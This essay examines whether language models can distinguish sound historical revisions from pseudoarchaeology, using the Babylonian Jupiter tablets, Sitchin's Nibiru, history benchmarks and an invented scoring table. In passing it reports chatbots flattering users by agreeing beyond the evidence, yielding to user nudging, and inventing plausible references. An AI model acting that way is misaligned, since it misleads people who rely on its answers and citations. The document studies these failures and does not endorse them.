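# Can language models tell legitimate historical revisionism from pseudoarchaeology?

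## Revising the ancient record, and three ways a model might judge a revision

Accounts of the ancient world change constantly as archaeologists open new sites, laboratories redate old finds, and specialists read tablets that earlier scholars misread or never saw. Some of their conclusions replace what handbooks taught a generation ago. Many popular writers on lost continents, alien builders and vanished super-civilizations also say the handbooks are wrong. Archaeologists call this popular work pseudoarchaeology and generally regard it as an imitation of archaeology rather than a branch of it.

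People now bring both sorts of claim to language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Companies train these models to predict text, then tune them to answer users. It is harder to establish whether a model can tell a sound revision from pseudoarchaeology than whether it answers correctly, because it can reach a correct answer by repeating what most specialists think, by weighing the evidence, or by agreeing with a user who happens to be right.

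### What counts as a revision

Revising history is about as old as writing it. An essay from the US National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) traces the practice back 2,500 years to Herodotus and Thucydides, and treats Herodotus's move away from the poets' fables as the first fundamental revision. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker observes in *Historiographic Revision and Revisionism* that every historian who does research is a revisionist in this sense, since beliefs about the past keep changing.

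"Revisionism" also has a pejorative sense. After the president of the American Historical Association wrote that all history is basically revisionist, a reader complained in a letter to the association's magazine that the term usually refers to "ignoring, distorting, denying, or falsifying evidence" for ideological ends (AHA, 2003). Both senses are in use, so some terms need defining.

Legitimate revisionism reinterprets the past using evidence that others can check, and it stays open to correction by specialists. For example, Lee (2026), in *We Were Wildly Off About Pre-European Indigenous Populations in Australia*, reported that a team writing in *Nature Human Behaviour* put the continent's Indigenous population in 1788 at more than two million, against a figure of about 300,000 that had stood for a century. The team's reason, which others can examine, is that the old figure rested largely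 on what observers saw after disease, dispossession and violence had already devastated the communities they were counting. The new estimate may still prove too high, but that would not make the revision illegitimate. Lee's article appeared the day after the paper, before other specialists could respond in print, and the old consensus was less settled than the headline suggests, since some historians had argued for far larger numbers from the 1980s on.

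Historical distortion is the denial or falsification of well-documented events, with Holocaust denial as the standard example. It is related to pseudoarchaeology but distinct from it. The website Southeast Asian Archaeology summarised a paper that discusses one case of each. Its case of distortion is the denial of unmarked graves at former residential schools for Indigenous children in North America. Its case of pseudoarchaeology is the treatment of Indigenous sites in *Ancient Apocalypse*, the television series of Graham Hancock, a writer who argues for a lost Ice Age civilization. Deniers have to dismiss records and witnesses, whereas a writer on the Ice Age has more room to speculate because there are no written records from the period. This distinction matters when reading AI research because *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) uses "revisionism" to mean what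 this section calls distortion.

Pseudoarchaeology consists of claims about the ancient past that imitate archaeology while ignoring its methods or the evidence against them. In the textbook chapter *Understanding Ancient Mysteries*, the archaeologist David Anderson stresses that its proponents start with a conclusion and misread the record as a result. The archaeologist Stephanie Halmhofer writes in SAPIENS's *Did Aliens Build the Pyramids?* that proponents share one core argument, that ancient people lacked the knowledge or ability for the achievements credited to them, so someone else must have been responsible. They rarely apply this argument to Greece or Italy. In a 2018 survey by Chapman University, 57 percent of American respondents believed in an ancient advanced civilization such as Atlantis, and 41 percent believed that aliens had visited the Earth in the ancient past.

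Announcing that a claim "overturns the textbooks" does not distinguish legitimate revisionism from pseudoarchaeology. Lee's headline could also be used for a book about Atlantis. Ignatius Donnelly, the former congressman whose *Atlantis: The Antediluvian World* (1882) popularized the sunken continent, claimed to have found an origin of civilization that professionals had missed. But the excavators of L'Anse aux Meadows in Newfoundland did find something professionals had missed. Archaeologists had treated the Norse tales of North America as myth, and they quickly changed their minds once the dig uncovered a Norse settlement. *Twisted Archaeology*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden (Konzuk, 2024), reports that the ancient historian Garrett Fagan counts "revolutionary" claims among the marks of pseudoarchaeology, along with selective data and vague definitions. Such claims are a fair warning sign,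 since most people who announce revolutions are mistaken, but a reader who relied on that sign alone would have rejected the Norse discovery too.

Subject matter is also a poor guide to whether a claim is pseudoarchaeology. The Solutrean hypothesis holds that people from south-western Europe settled the east coast of North America between 17,000 and 20,000 years ago. Archaeologists widely reject it, but evidence can count for or against it. Halmhofer describes how writers on white nationalist websites turn the Solutreans into a white population that Indigenous peoples violently displaced, and ignore the science suggesting that the Solutreans had darker skin. Both versions propose the same migration, but their proponents handle the evidence differently.

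### The marks archaeologists go by, and how they mislead

Most archaeologists would start with context, meaning where an object lay and what lay around it. Anderson's example is the Kensington Runestone, a slab that a Swedish-born farmer found in Minnesota in 1898, with a runic inscription about a party of Norse explorers in the fourteenth century. The stone came out of an empty field. Archaeologists have since excavated hundreds of sites in Minnesota without finding any other sign of the Norse, even though explorers leave rubbish behind. Advocates of the stone give this single anomalous object more weight than all of that evidence.

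Archaeological context can mislead where few people have looked. Before the excavation in Newfoundland, it was reasonable to doubt the Norse tales because no Norse objects had been found in North America, but the doubt turned out to be wrong. The lack of Norse objects in Minnesota is stronger evidence because so many people have dug there.

Independent dating means checking whether methods that could fail separately give the same age. For the runestone, the second method was linguistic. Henrik Williams, a linguist, showed that neither the runes nor the language fit the fourteenth century; one term, for a journey of exploration, came into widespread use only in the sixteenth. A single late word would be weak evidence, because people may use a word long before it appears in any surviving text, so the argument depends on the whole inscription. A correct laboratory date can also fail to support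 a claim, as when the age of a soil sample has no bearing on the wall that somebody says people built there.

A model might also judge a revision by how it treats contrary evidence. Donnelly argued that the Egyptians and the Maya had both fled Atlantis, citing similarities such as writing and upright stone monuments. He passed over their differences in language, technology and date. The Classic Maya cities were at their height almost a thousand years after the last pharaoh. At the fortress of Saksaywaman in Peru, Inka masons fitted enormous many-sided blocks together without mortar, and some visitors conclude that Atlanteans or aliens did the work. At other Inka sites, a few blocks still have the small knobs against which the builders worked wooden levers. Anyone who credits the walls to Atlantis has to explain these knobs, which remain because the empire fell before the builders could trim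 them off.

This mark is easy to fake, because a writer can answer twenty objections at length and leave out the one that matters. It can also count against good archaeologists, who sometimes treat contrary evidence poorly when it threatens a position they have held for decades. The Clovis people were once thought to be the first settlers of the Americas, and Anderson concedes that for a period anyone who reported older finds met disbelief.

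That concession also bears on openness to correction. Proponents of Clovis gave way slowly as the evidence mounted. Pseudoarchaeologists, Anderson notes, treat every dismissal as proof that the profession is closed-minded, or even that it is hiding the truth. But openness shows itself over years and across a whole community, so a single exchange can mislead, since the specialist may be curt while the Atlantis author is charming and eager for debate.

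Language models face an extra difficulty because most of these marks concern what happened in the ground, in the laboratory or in the years after publication. A model usually has only a paragraph of text, in which a practised writer can imitate every mark.

### Where a model's verdict comes from

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, including excavation reports, encyclopedia articles, ancient-aliens forums, and refutations of those forums. The prediction task does not label any of this text as true. The opening of a passage also strongly affects what the model predicts, because a text that begins like a post on a lost-civilization forum usually continues that way.

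Michelle Richards, Michael-Shawn Fletcher and Anthony Romano, three researchers at the University of Melbourne, warned publicly about this in September 2026. Their article in the university's magazine Pursuit, *AI is distorting archaeology and flattening Indigenous Knowledge* (2026), describes a Google image search for "cultural heritage Australia" that returned, near the top, what looked like a photograph of giant carved stone heads in a red desert. The heads do not exist, and an image generator had made the picture. The Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor's *Áltudományos elméletekkel torzítja a régészetet a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reported the researchers' explanation that systems that only predict the next word or piece of an image from statistical patterns easily amplify fringe theories. It also reported their examples from the Pacific and Australia, including the statues of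 Rapa Nui, the Gwion Gwion rock art of the Kimberley, and Nan Madol, a basalt city in Micronesia that Western theorists have often credited to a vanished superior race instead of its Saudeleur builders. The researchers are concerned about harm to public trust in science and to Indigenous communities, who lose the credit for their ancestors' work and control over their own knowledge.

The warning deserves attention, but it leaves open whether language models can tell legitimate revisionism from pseudoarchaeology. A fake photograph in a search result is evidence that generated material is circulating, but not of how a chatbot answers when somebody asks who built Nan Madol. The argument from prediction doesn't settle the question either, because a system that reproduces patterns in text will reproduce refutations of pseudoarchaeology as well as its claims, in whatever proportion and context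 they appeared in the training data.

Training text also makes models lag behind current scholarship, which particularly affects sound revisions because they are newer than the views they correct. After its training cutoff, a model gets no new text unless it searches the web, and even in text from before the cutoff, older scholarship can outweigh newer work. *Artificial Intelligence and the Interpretation of the Past* (2025), a study from the universities of Maine and Chicago, compared AI-generated text and images of Neanderthals with published archaeological knowledge and found that the AI material reflected dated scholarship.

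Companies then tune the model by collecting people's judgements of different answers and adjusting it towards the answers they prefer. People like agreement as well as accuracy, and *PseudoBench* (2026), a test of AI research agents from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and two universities, follows earlier work in linking this training to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user beyond what the evidence warrants. The Rochester Institute of Technology's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes a study there in which five popular chatbots gave way in varying degrees to nudging from users, for instance when a user insisted on a film scene that did not exist. Tuning can also have the opposite effect, because a company that penalises misinformation heavily may end up with a model that treats any departure from the standard account as suspect.

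Web search can make up for the lag. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found that all the models that were initially wrong about a fake picture of a Ryanair plane and a miscaptioned political video got them right after its fact checks appeared online. (OpenAI objected that Full Fact had tested its models through a programming interface, which is not how ordinary users use ChatGPT.) In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* described a trial with 30 questions based on false Chinese, Iranian and Russian narratives. The chatbots did surprisingly well, while the AI summaries above search results called for more caution, depending on the product. Both tests concern current news, which professional fact-checkers cover within days, but a new paper about an ancient site may get no coverage for months except its own press release.

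### Deferring, weighing and mirroring

A model's verdicts could follow any of three policies. "Policy" here means only a pattern in the answers, whatever goes on inside the system.

A model using consensus deference judges a claim by what most specialists or authoritative sources say. This is a respectable policy, and most people follow it about most things. Its weakness is that the model repeats every error the specialists make until they correct it.

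Evidence tracking means changing one's confidence in proportion to the strength of the evidence for and against. Tucker (2025), in *Historiographic Reasoning*, applies Bayesian probability to reasoning about the past, and the basic rule is short:

> odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The runestone can again serve as an example, with invented numbers. Someone who has just read the inscription thinks a Norse expedition to Minnesota is as likely as not, or odds of 1 to 1. If the expedition happened, the chance that hundreds of excavations would miss every other trace of it might be 1 in 20. If it never happened, finding no trace is close to certain. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1/20, so the odds fall to 1 to 20 and confidence drops from 50 percent to about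 5. The late vocabulary lowers confidence further because the stone itself no longer counts as evidence. A weaker finding, such as a dozen excavations without a trace, should change confidence much less. Changing confidence in proportion to the strength of the evidence distinguishes tracking from having a fixed opinion that happens to be correct.

A model that mirrors the user's framing judges a revision by how the user words the question, including any sign of what the user believes or hopes to hear. It finds merit in the lost continent theory when the user seems enthusiastic and rejects it when the user seems doubtful.

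All three kinds of model will answer no if asked, in a neutral or sceptical tone, whether aliens built the Egyptian pyramids. A deferring model answers no because Egyptologists reject the claim, a tracking model because the evidence is against it, and a mirroring model because the user has shown no wish for a yes. All three would therefore score very well on a thousand such questions, and the scores would not show which policy a model follows.

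The three kinds of model give different answers only when consensus, evidence and framing conflict. If a well-supported revision is new and most specialists have not yet accepted it, a deferring model rates it low and a tracking model rates it high. If a journal publishes a claim about an ancient site on poor evidence, a model that treats peer review as consensus will rate the claim high until the journal retracts it, while a tracking model should doubt it from the start. In both cases, a mirroring model's rating depends on who is asking.

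Real behaviour will be harder to classify, partly because consensus is itself evidence. Specialists have handled the finds and the model has not, so a model that tracks the evidence well should give their agreement considerable weight, and more where the evidence is technically harder to assess. A user's framing can also be informative, for example when she says she excavated the site. To distinguish the policies, an experimenter has to change one thing at a time. If the reported evidence changed but the reported opinion of specialists did not, a deferring model would keep its original judgement. A mirroring model would change its judgement when the user's attitude changed, even with no new facts.

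### Two measures and an invented example

Credence is the probability or score a model gives to a claim being true. Two quantities built from it do most of the work:

> discrimination gap = average credence in sound claims − average credence in unsound claims

> framing shift = credence when a believer asks − credence when a sceptic asks, for the same claim

A good judge needs both a large gap and a framing shift near zero. A model that answered 0.5 to everything would have no framing shift, but it would be useless because its gap would also be zero.

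This invented example uses four claims about an ancient kingdom. The first is that an earthquake destroyed its harbour town; several dating methods support this and specialists accept it. The second is that its hill fort was built 600 years before the date given in the handbooks; two laboratories have dated it independently, but most specialists remain unconvinced. The third is that its king list gives true lengths of reign; this is the handbook view, although newly dated inscriptions contradict it. The fourth is that survivors of a sunken empire taught its builders; specialists reject this and no evidence supports it. The first two claims are sound and the last two are unsound. A believer and then a sceptic ask about each claim, and each cell gives the credence for each of them in that order.

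| Invented claim | Consensus deference | Evidence tracking | Mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake (sound, accepted) | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.85 / 0.15 |
| Older fort (sound, not yet accepted) | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.85 / 0.15 |
| King list (unsound, still accepted) | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.85 / 0.15 |
| Sunken empire (unsound, rejected) | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.85 / 0.15 |
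| Discrimination gap | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Average framing shift | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

The deferring model's gap is (0.90 + 0.20)/2 − (0.80 + 0.10)/2 = 0.10. The tracking model's is (0.90 + 0.80)/2 − (0.20 + 0.10)/2 = 0.70. This difference comes entirely from the middle two rows. If the test included only the earthquake and the sunken empire, both models would have a gap of 0.80.

A careless test could also overrate the mirroring model. Most educated people would naturally ask about the sound claims in a believer's voice and the unsound ones in a sceptic's. If the experimenter does this, the mirroring model's gap is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, the same as the tracking model's.

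These measures have two practical problems. The first is that models do not always give the same answer twice. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes an experiment in which free versions of ChatGPT, tested in 2024 and 2025, judged whether research supported a given hypothesis and gave different verdicts when the researchers repeated the question. A single credence is therefore a poor measurement, and an experimenter should average many repeats before interpreting a shift. The second problem is that specialists decide in practice which claims are sound, so for most settled questions the answer key is the consensus, and a model that defers to specialists will score very well. Historical reversals do not solve this, because their outcomes are already in a current model's training data. The most informative test material is a revision newer than the model's training cutoff, presented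 with web search off and the evidence supplied, or an invented case like the one above.

### What researchers have tested so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that gives language models matched sound and unsound claims about the ancient past. The history and archaeology benchmarks listed in *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI reasoning across the sciences, measure knowledge and reading. One draws 36,000 data points from a databank on more than 600 past societies, another holds 10,250 samples for the analysis of artefacts, and a third covers ancient writing systems. A model could have plenty of knowledge and reading ability and still judge disputed claims poorly.

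Tests of pseudoscience tend to leave out either archaeology or legitimate revisionism. The 200 claims in *PseudoBench* come from five fields, ranging from physics to "mystic energy", but not archaeology. The benchmark excludes frontier hypotheses and real controversies by design, so a system that refused everything unorthodox would do very well on it. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) comes closest to the design needed here, with credibility scores and control prompts, but it covers ethnonationalist theory.

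The study closest in subject is by Ortu and colleagues, who assembled 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, all from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries, and paired a factual account of each with a documented distortion. They had five mid-sized models write about the events in 11 formats, such as museum labels and newspaper articles, and three other models judged which account each text resembled. Under neutral prompts, the share of texts that the judges did not place closer to the factual account ranged from about 11 percent for Grok-3-mini to 32 percent for Mistral-7B. When the prompts asked for the distorted version, the share rose to between 81 and 97 percent. The shift is large, but because these prompts were instructions to write a particular text, it measures how readily the models comply. We can't tell from these figures how the same models would answer a believer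 who sincerely asks whether the distorted version is true.

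## Babylonian astronomers and the path of Jupiter

Cuneiform tablets are the basis of both an accepted revision in the history of mathematics and one of the best-known theories about ancient aliens. The revision is sound and the theory is not, so the two claims form a matched pair.

Mathieu Ossendrijver, an astrophysicist turned historian at Humboldt University in Berlin, published the revision in the journal *Science* in 2016. He argued in *Ancient Babylonian astronomers calculated Jupiter's position from the area under a time-velocity graph* that astronomers working between 350 and 50 BCE calculated how far Jupiter had moved by finding the area of a trapezoid. The trapezoid's two parallel sides stood for the planet's speed at the start and end of a period, and its width stood for the time between.

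This contradicted two beliefs historians held. About 450 tablets of mathematical astronomy survive from Babylon and Uruk. Most are tables of computed positions, and about 110 give instructions for computing. Historians thought the astronomers who wrote them used only arithmetic, even though other Babylonian mathematical texts are full of geometry. Historians also traced the idea of distance as an area in a graph of speed against time to the fourteenth century, when scholars at Merton College, Oxford, stated that a steadily accelerating body covers the same distance as one moving at its average speed, and Nicole Oresme in Paris proved it with a trapezoid. The Babylonian calculations are at least 1,400 years older.

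### From five tablets to one planet

Instructions about a trapezoid on four damaged tablets, which Ossendrijver labels B to E, had long puzzled specialists. Three of the tablets belong to collections of procedures for Jupiter, but only one preserves the planet's name within the trapezoid passage. According to a news article in the same issue (Cowen, 2016), a retired colleague visited Ossendrijver late in 2014 with old photographs of an uncatalogued tablet in the British Museum. The photographs were blurry, but some of the tablet's numbers matched those in the trapezoid texts.

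This fifth tablet, Text A, is about four centimetres across and nearly intact. It contains no geometry and does not name Jupiter, but two close duplicates name the planet and identify the first number as its daily movement. The numbers in Text A therefore link the trapezoid to Jupiter.

The calculation starts on the day Jupiter first becomes visible before dawn. Its apparent movement along the ecliptic, the Sun's yearly path among the stars, then slows from 12 arcminutes a day to 9.5 over 60 days (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). The scribe of Text A adds the two speeds, halves the sum and multiplies by 60:

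> (12 + 9.5) / 2 × 60 = 645 arcminutes = 10.75 degrees

Babylonian astronomers counted in sixties, so historians transcribe this result as 10;45, meaning 10 and 45 sixtieths. Text A then covers the next 60 days, during which Jupiter's speed drops to 1.5 arcminutes a day and the planet moves a further 5.5 degrees. The number 10;45 appears again on two of the trapezoid tablets, where the scribes call it the "area".

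Ossendrijver inferred by elimination that the speed falls at a steady rate, which no scribe wrote down. If the speed had stayed constant, the total would be that speed times 60. A steady fall makes the totals exact, whereas a quadratic curve would make them only rough approximations, which is unlikely because some Babylonian scholars of the period could sum quadratic series exactly.

The second part of the procedure finds when Jupiter has covered half of the 10.75 degrees. This happens before day 30, because the planet moves faster at the beginning. In geometrical terms, the astronomer has to cut the trapezoid into two parts of equal area. By the time the speed has dropped to some value *v*, the distance covered is proportional to 12² − *v*², so the square of the halfway speed must lie midway between the squares of the first and last speeds:

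> halfway speed = √((12² + 9.5²) / 2) ≈ 10.82 arcminutes a day

> halfway day = 60 × (12 − 10.82) / (12 − 9.5) ≈ 28.3

Text E contains a slightly larger number, 10;50, which is most plausibly the same speed after rounding. With that value the answer is exactly 28 days, leaving 32 days, and both numbers are on the tablet. The scribe then started to compute the area of the second part, probably as a check. The result has broken off, but because of the rounding it would have been 5.42 degrees instead of the exact half, 5.375.

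### Why specialists accepted the reading

John Steele, a historian of astronomy at Brown University who took no part in the work, called it "an extremely important contribution" in Cowen's article, and Alexander Jones of New York University was just as enthusiastic. Two quotations on publication day are weak evidence of consensus, but other specialists could check the reasoning themselves.

The best reason to accept the trapezoid reading is that it accounts for 10;50, 28 and 32 together, in lines of Text E that nobody had understood before. The method also had precedents, since Babylonian mathematicians were dividing trapezoids into equal parts between 2000 and 1800 BCE, and one of their tablets ends with the same kind of check. Ossendrijver later traced the origins of the procedure in *Bisecting the trapezoid*.

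Ossendrijver also made his interpretation easy to challenge. He published museum numbers, photographs, transcriptions and translations, marked the signs he could not read, and corrected his own earlier editions. His interpretation depends on a correction to the ancient text. The first number in the line looks like 27, but the calculation requires 28. He reports this and attributes it to damage or a scribe's slip, pointing out that the next instruction uses 28 and that 60 minus 32 is 28. This is a good argument, and readers who doubt it can use the material he published to contest it.

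The tablets have poor archaeological context, a weakness that counted heavily against the Kensington Runestone. Diggers removed them from the ground in Iraq in the nineteenth century without recording where they lay. Specialists assign them to Babylon because they came from the same digs as thousands of related tablets, some of which mention the city's main temple. Their dates are also inferred, from the coordinate system the scribes used and the date range of similar dated tablets. So a sound revision can rest on evidence without a recorded findspot, provided that enough comparable material survives to make up for it.

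The discovery is narrower than some of the coverage suggests. Cowen's article ran under the headline "Ancient Babylonians took first steps to calculus", and Current World Archaeology's *By Jupiter* described the method as anticipating modern integral calculus. The method does find the area under a graph, as integration does, but the graphs have straight edges, and the tablets contain no general method for curves and no proof. Ossendrijver calls the calculation a concrete example of the Oxford rule, and he told Current World Archaeology only that astronomers may have used it for other planets. There is no evidence that Oxford scholars learned the rule from Babylon. The novelty, he explained in an interview carried by Scientific American, is that the trapezoid exists in a mathematical space, whereas Greek astronomers of the time applied geometry to real space.

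### Sitchin's twelfth planet

In *The 12th Planet* (1976), the writer Zecharia Sitchin claimed that Mesopotamian texts record an undiscovered planet called Nibiru, which returns to the inner solar system every 3,600 years. He wrote that its inhabitants came to Earth for gold and engineered humans to mine it. He reached twelve by counting the Sun, the Moon, nine planets including Pluto, and Nibiru.

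The real achievements of Babylonian astronomers make the theory seem more plausible. If they could calculate Jupiter's position this well, it may seem a small step to suppose they also knew of a planet that modern astronomers have missed.

Nibiru is a Babylonian name that comes from an Akkadian word for a crossing. Scribes used it for the star of Marduk, the chief god of Babylon, and they usually meant Jupiter. Sitchin took it to mean a planet that crosses the solar system between Mars and Jupiter. He couldn't check that orbit against Babylonian tables of planetary positions, because they cover only the five planets visible to the naked eye.

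Ossendrijver's tablets include a different word that he also translates as "crossing". He calls the translation tentative, then tests it. In Text B, the crossing is in the middle of Jupiter's path, and the 28 days in Text E are the time the planet takes to get halfway. If the scribe had written 40, that would have been evidence against the translation.

Sitchin's most famous piece of evidence is VA 243, a cylinder seal in Berlin that shows a star among eleven dots. He identified the star as the Sun and the dots as the other bodies in his proposed solar system. The inscription consists of personal names, and Mesopotamian artists usually drew the Sun differently. An engraver might cut a star among dots whether or not anyone knew of a twelfth planet, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the seal should hardly change anyone's confidence in Sitchin's claim. The numbers in Text E have a much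 higher ratio because a mistaken reading would be unlikely to produce them.

Another problem is that Sitchin interpreted the common Sumerian word *mu* as a flying vehicle in passages where Assyriologists read "name". His interpretation contradicts the bilingual word lists of Mesopotamian scribes, who wrote Sumerian professionally and paired *mu* with the Akkadian word for "name".

Ossendrijver came from astrophysics and, like Sitchin, gave old texts a meaning that no specialist had seen in them, so Sitchin's being an outsider does not explain all of this. But Ossendrijver's reading makes predictions about particular signs on particular tablets, which other people can check at the British Museum.

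### What a correct verdict would prove

A model that endorsed Ossendrijver's reading and rejected Sitchin's would have a large discrimination gap on this pair, but it could have reached both verdicts from memory. The *Science* paper, the praise from Steele and Jones and the press coverage have been online since 2016, and refutations of Sitchin are older still. (A model that relied mainly on older handbooks might even get the sound claim wrong and insist that Babylonian astronomy was purely arithmetical.)

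Altering the evidence would be a better test than asking the model for its reasons, since the reasons are in the training text too. If the tablets gave the area as 12;45 while the speeds and the 60 days stayed the same, the average speed multiplied by the time would no longer equal the area. A model that weighs evidence should then lose confidence in the trapezoid reading, while one that only recognises a famous discovery would still endorse it.

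This test still has a flaw, because a model trained on the real paper could reasonably treat 12;45 as a typing error. It would be better to invent tablets about Saturn with unfamiliar speeds. The numbers could be consistent in half of the tablets and inconsistent in the other half, with the same expert opinion attached to every tablet. The experimenter could also give Sitchin's side a fair chance by inventing a tablet that lists the positions of a sixth planet over several centuries. This would help distinguish a model that tracks evidence, which should treat the tablet as serious evidence, from one that has only learned to dismiss Nibiru.

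### What the history benchmarks measure

So far, researchers have measured how much models know about specialist history. The most thorough attempt for the ancient world is *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, by Hauser, Kondor and colleagues. They drew on the Seshat Global History Databank, in which researchers record features of past societies, such as whether a society had writing, along with the scholarly source for each entry. For each feature, society and period, the model had to choose among four answers: present, absent, inferred present or inferred absent. The last two apply when direct evidence is thin and scholars rely on indirect clues.

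The team tested seven models in August 2024. Each model received four worked examples and an instruction to answer as a history expert, and it gave its reasoning before its answer. The team measured balanced accuracy, which is the average success rate across the four possible answers, so random guessing scores 25 percent. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with 46 percent, and the small Llama-3.1-8B did worst, with 33.6 percent. Rescaled so that guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 100, GPT-4 Turbo's result is 28.

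Stanford AIMS Lab's database page *HiST-LLM* lists GPT-4 Turbo at about 53 percent on the same benchmark, apparently counting plain correct answers. That score is less impressive than it looks, because "present" is the right answer 47 percent of the time. A program that always answered "present" would score 47 percent by this measure and 25 percent by the balanced one.

Hauser and colleagues reduced the choice to present or absent to test whether the models knew the facts but had trouble distinguishing evidence from inference. The best score was 63.2 percent, with guessing at 50, which in relative terms was no further above chance than before. Missing knowledge therefore seems to account for much of the problem.

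GPT-4 Turbo did best on Latin America, at 49.2 percent, and worst on Oceania, at 38.0 percent. It scored 42.6 percent on Sub-Saharan Africa and 44.4 percent on Europe, so its results don't simply favor the West. On southern Mesopotamia, where Babylonian astronomers worked, it scored 46.0 percent, the same as its overall figure. Most of the better models scored higher on early periods than on recent ones. GPT-4 Turbo scored 55.3 percent on 8000 to 6000 BCE and 38.7 percent on the centuries after 1500 CE.

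Hauser and colleagues concluded that the models fall short of experts, but they did not give experts the test, and a specialist on Babylon might struggle with questions about Hawaii. Outside experts had reviewed only about 14,000 of the 36,000 entries, although the team expects further review to change fewer than 5 percent of the rest. The models are also more than two years old, a long time in this field. The researchers' institute, the Complexity Science Hub, announced plans to test newer ones such as OpenAI's o3, but in June 2026 *Reasoning4Sciences* reported that nobody had yet systematically evaluated o1, o3 or DeepSeek-R1 on historical or archaeological tasks. These three models are built to work through a problem before answering.

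HiST-LLM mainly tests memory, as its designers acknowledge. Its distinction between evidenced and inferred facts comes closer to testing judgement, because a model must identify what kind of support a fact has, although it can memorise that too.

Later models do far better on school examinations. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the Polish school-leaving history papers for 2023 to 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above 96 percent, against an average of 44.1 percent for human candidates, and results on antiquity were close to the maximum. The official answers are online, so the models may have seen them in training. But scores were lowest on questions about Poland under communism, which the researchers would not expect if the models had simply memorised the answers.

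The errors are more relevant to archaeology than the scores are. On one question about the order in which documents were written, six of the eight models failed on every attempt. They relied on what each document described and neglected who had written it and when. Sitchin made a similar mistake when he read myths as reports of events. The exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, so some newer models can handle at least this question.

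The essay results are more worrying because models tended to agree with the proposition in the question even on topics that called for arguing against it. GPT-5.4 failed to argue against it in two thirds of such essays, while the older Claude 3.7 correctly did so in 77.8 percent. An essay question frames its topic, so these results suggest that a model can know plenty of history and still accept the question's framing. Essays that took the wrong side averaged 14.68 points out of 15, and those that took the right side averaged 14.69, so the marks gave almost no sign of the problem.

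Scores fall again on harder questions. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) tests 18 models on 400 questions that specialists wrote about the Chinese imperial examinations, marked against 10,891 detailed criteria. Even the best models struggled with complex research questions. Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five history benchmarks and found that performance collapses when the models could not have seen the questions in training, and when open answers replace multiple choice. He concluded that historical reasoning is beyond current frontier models. However, he submitted the paper in November 2025, and the Polish essays show that open answers alone are no longer difficult for a strong model. Previous exposure to the answers is harder to rule out, and it also makes the Jupiter tablets a poor test.

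### Citing the literature without having read it

Dirk Spennemann, a heritage researcher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, tried to find out what archaeological literature ChatGPT draws on. In *What has ChatGPT read?*, Spennemann (2023) asked the GPT-3.5 version for lists of references on four topics and looked up all 560. Just under a third were correct. The share was 68.7 percent for archaeological theory but only 3.6 percent for Australian archaeology. The invented references combined real authors with plausible titles and genuine journals, so a casual reader would have had no reason to doubt them.

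*The Origins and Veracity of References ‘Cited’ by Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Spennemann, 2025) repeated the study and found a large improvement. In February 2025, GPT-4o invented 10 percent of its references and DeepSeek 7 percent. ScholarGPT, a version of ChatGPT aimed at academics, invented 26 percent.

Spennemann also tested whether the models had been trained on the text of the works they cited. He removed a name from sentences in three archaeology books and asked the models to supply it. None did so reliably, and some of the correct answers came from context. Three of the four models always supplied "Glock" in a sentence about shooting at beer cans with "police-issue ... pistols", which a reader who had never opened the book could also guess. When "Sapir" was removed from the series "Boas, Kroeber, Sapir", GPT-3.5 gave three other anthropologists.

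Spennemann also found that every genuine reference he checked appeared on Wikipedia or a sister site, and inferred that the models got much of their archaeological information there. His evidence doesn't establish this. Well-known works are cited widely, on Wikipedia and elsewhere, so the overlap would exist even if the models had learned the titles from journals. A model can also train on a book without being able to reproduce its sentences. His tests do show that a chatbot can give a correct and relevant reference without being able to complete a sentence from the work. A model that supports its verdict on the Jupiter tablets with an accurate citation of Ossendrijver may therefore have learned the title and conclusion but not details such as the 27 that should be a 28.

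## The Antikythera mechanism and its successive reconstructions

Ossendrijver's revision came in a single paper, but accounts of the Antikythera mechanism, a Greek bronze device for astronomical calculation, have changed several times in fifty years. Researchers still disagree about parts of the current account. A model that answers questions about the device needs information about that account and the strength of the evidence for each part.

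Divers recovered the mechanism in 1901 from a shipwreck off the island of Antikythera. *The Epoch Dates of the Antikythera Mechanism* (Jones, 2020) uses the ship's coins and pottery to date the wreck to 60 BCE, give or take ten years. About a third of the device survives, in 82 fragments containing 30 corroded gears. A single input turned all the gears, which moved pointers on two faces. The front had a zodiac dial surrounded by a ring with the Egyptian months. The back had two large spiral dials. The upper one counted 235 lunar months, which make almost exactly 19 years. The lower one counted the 223 months of the Saros, a Babylonian cycle after which eclipses roughly repeat.

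### Price's gears and the X-ray scans

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price worked out the basic layout and published a full study, *Gears from the Greeks*, in 1974. The easiest part to check is the train of gears that drives the Moon's pointer. When one gear drives another, the number of turns the second makes for each turn of the first equals the first gear's tooth count divided by the second's. The Moon's train has three such pairs, each starting on the axle where the previous one ended:

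> 64/38 × 48/24 × 127/32 = 254/19 ≈ 13.37

The Sun's pointer turns once a year, and the Moon's pointer goes round the zodiac 254 times in 19 years, or about 13.37 times a year. This matches the real Moon, which overtakes the Sun 235 times in 19 years, once for each lunar month. The Sun appears to go round the zodiac 19 times in that period, so the Moon must complete 235 + 19 = 254 circuits.

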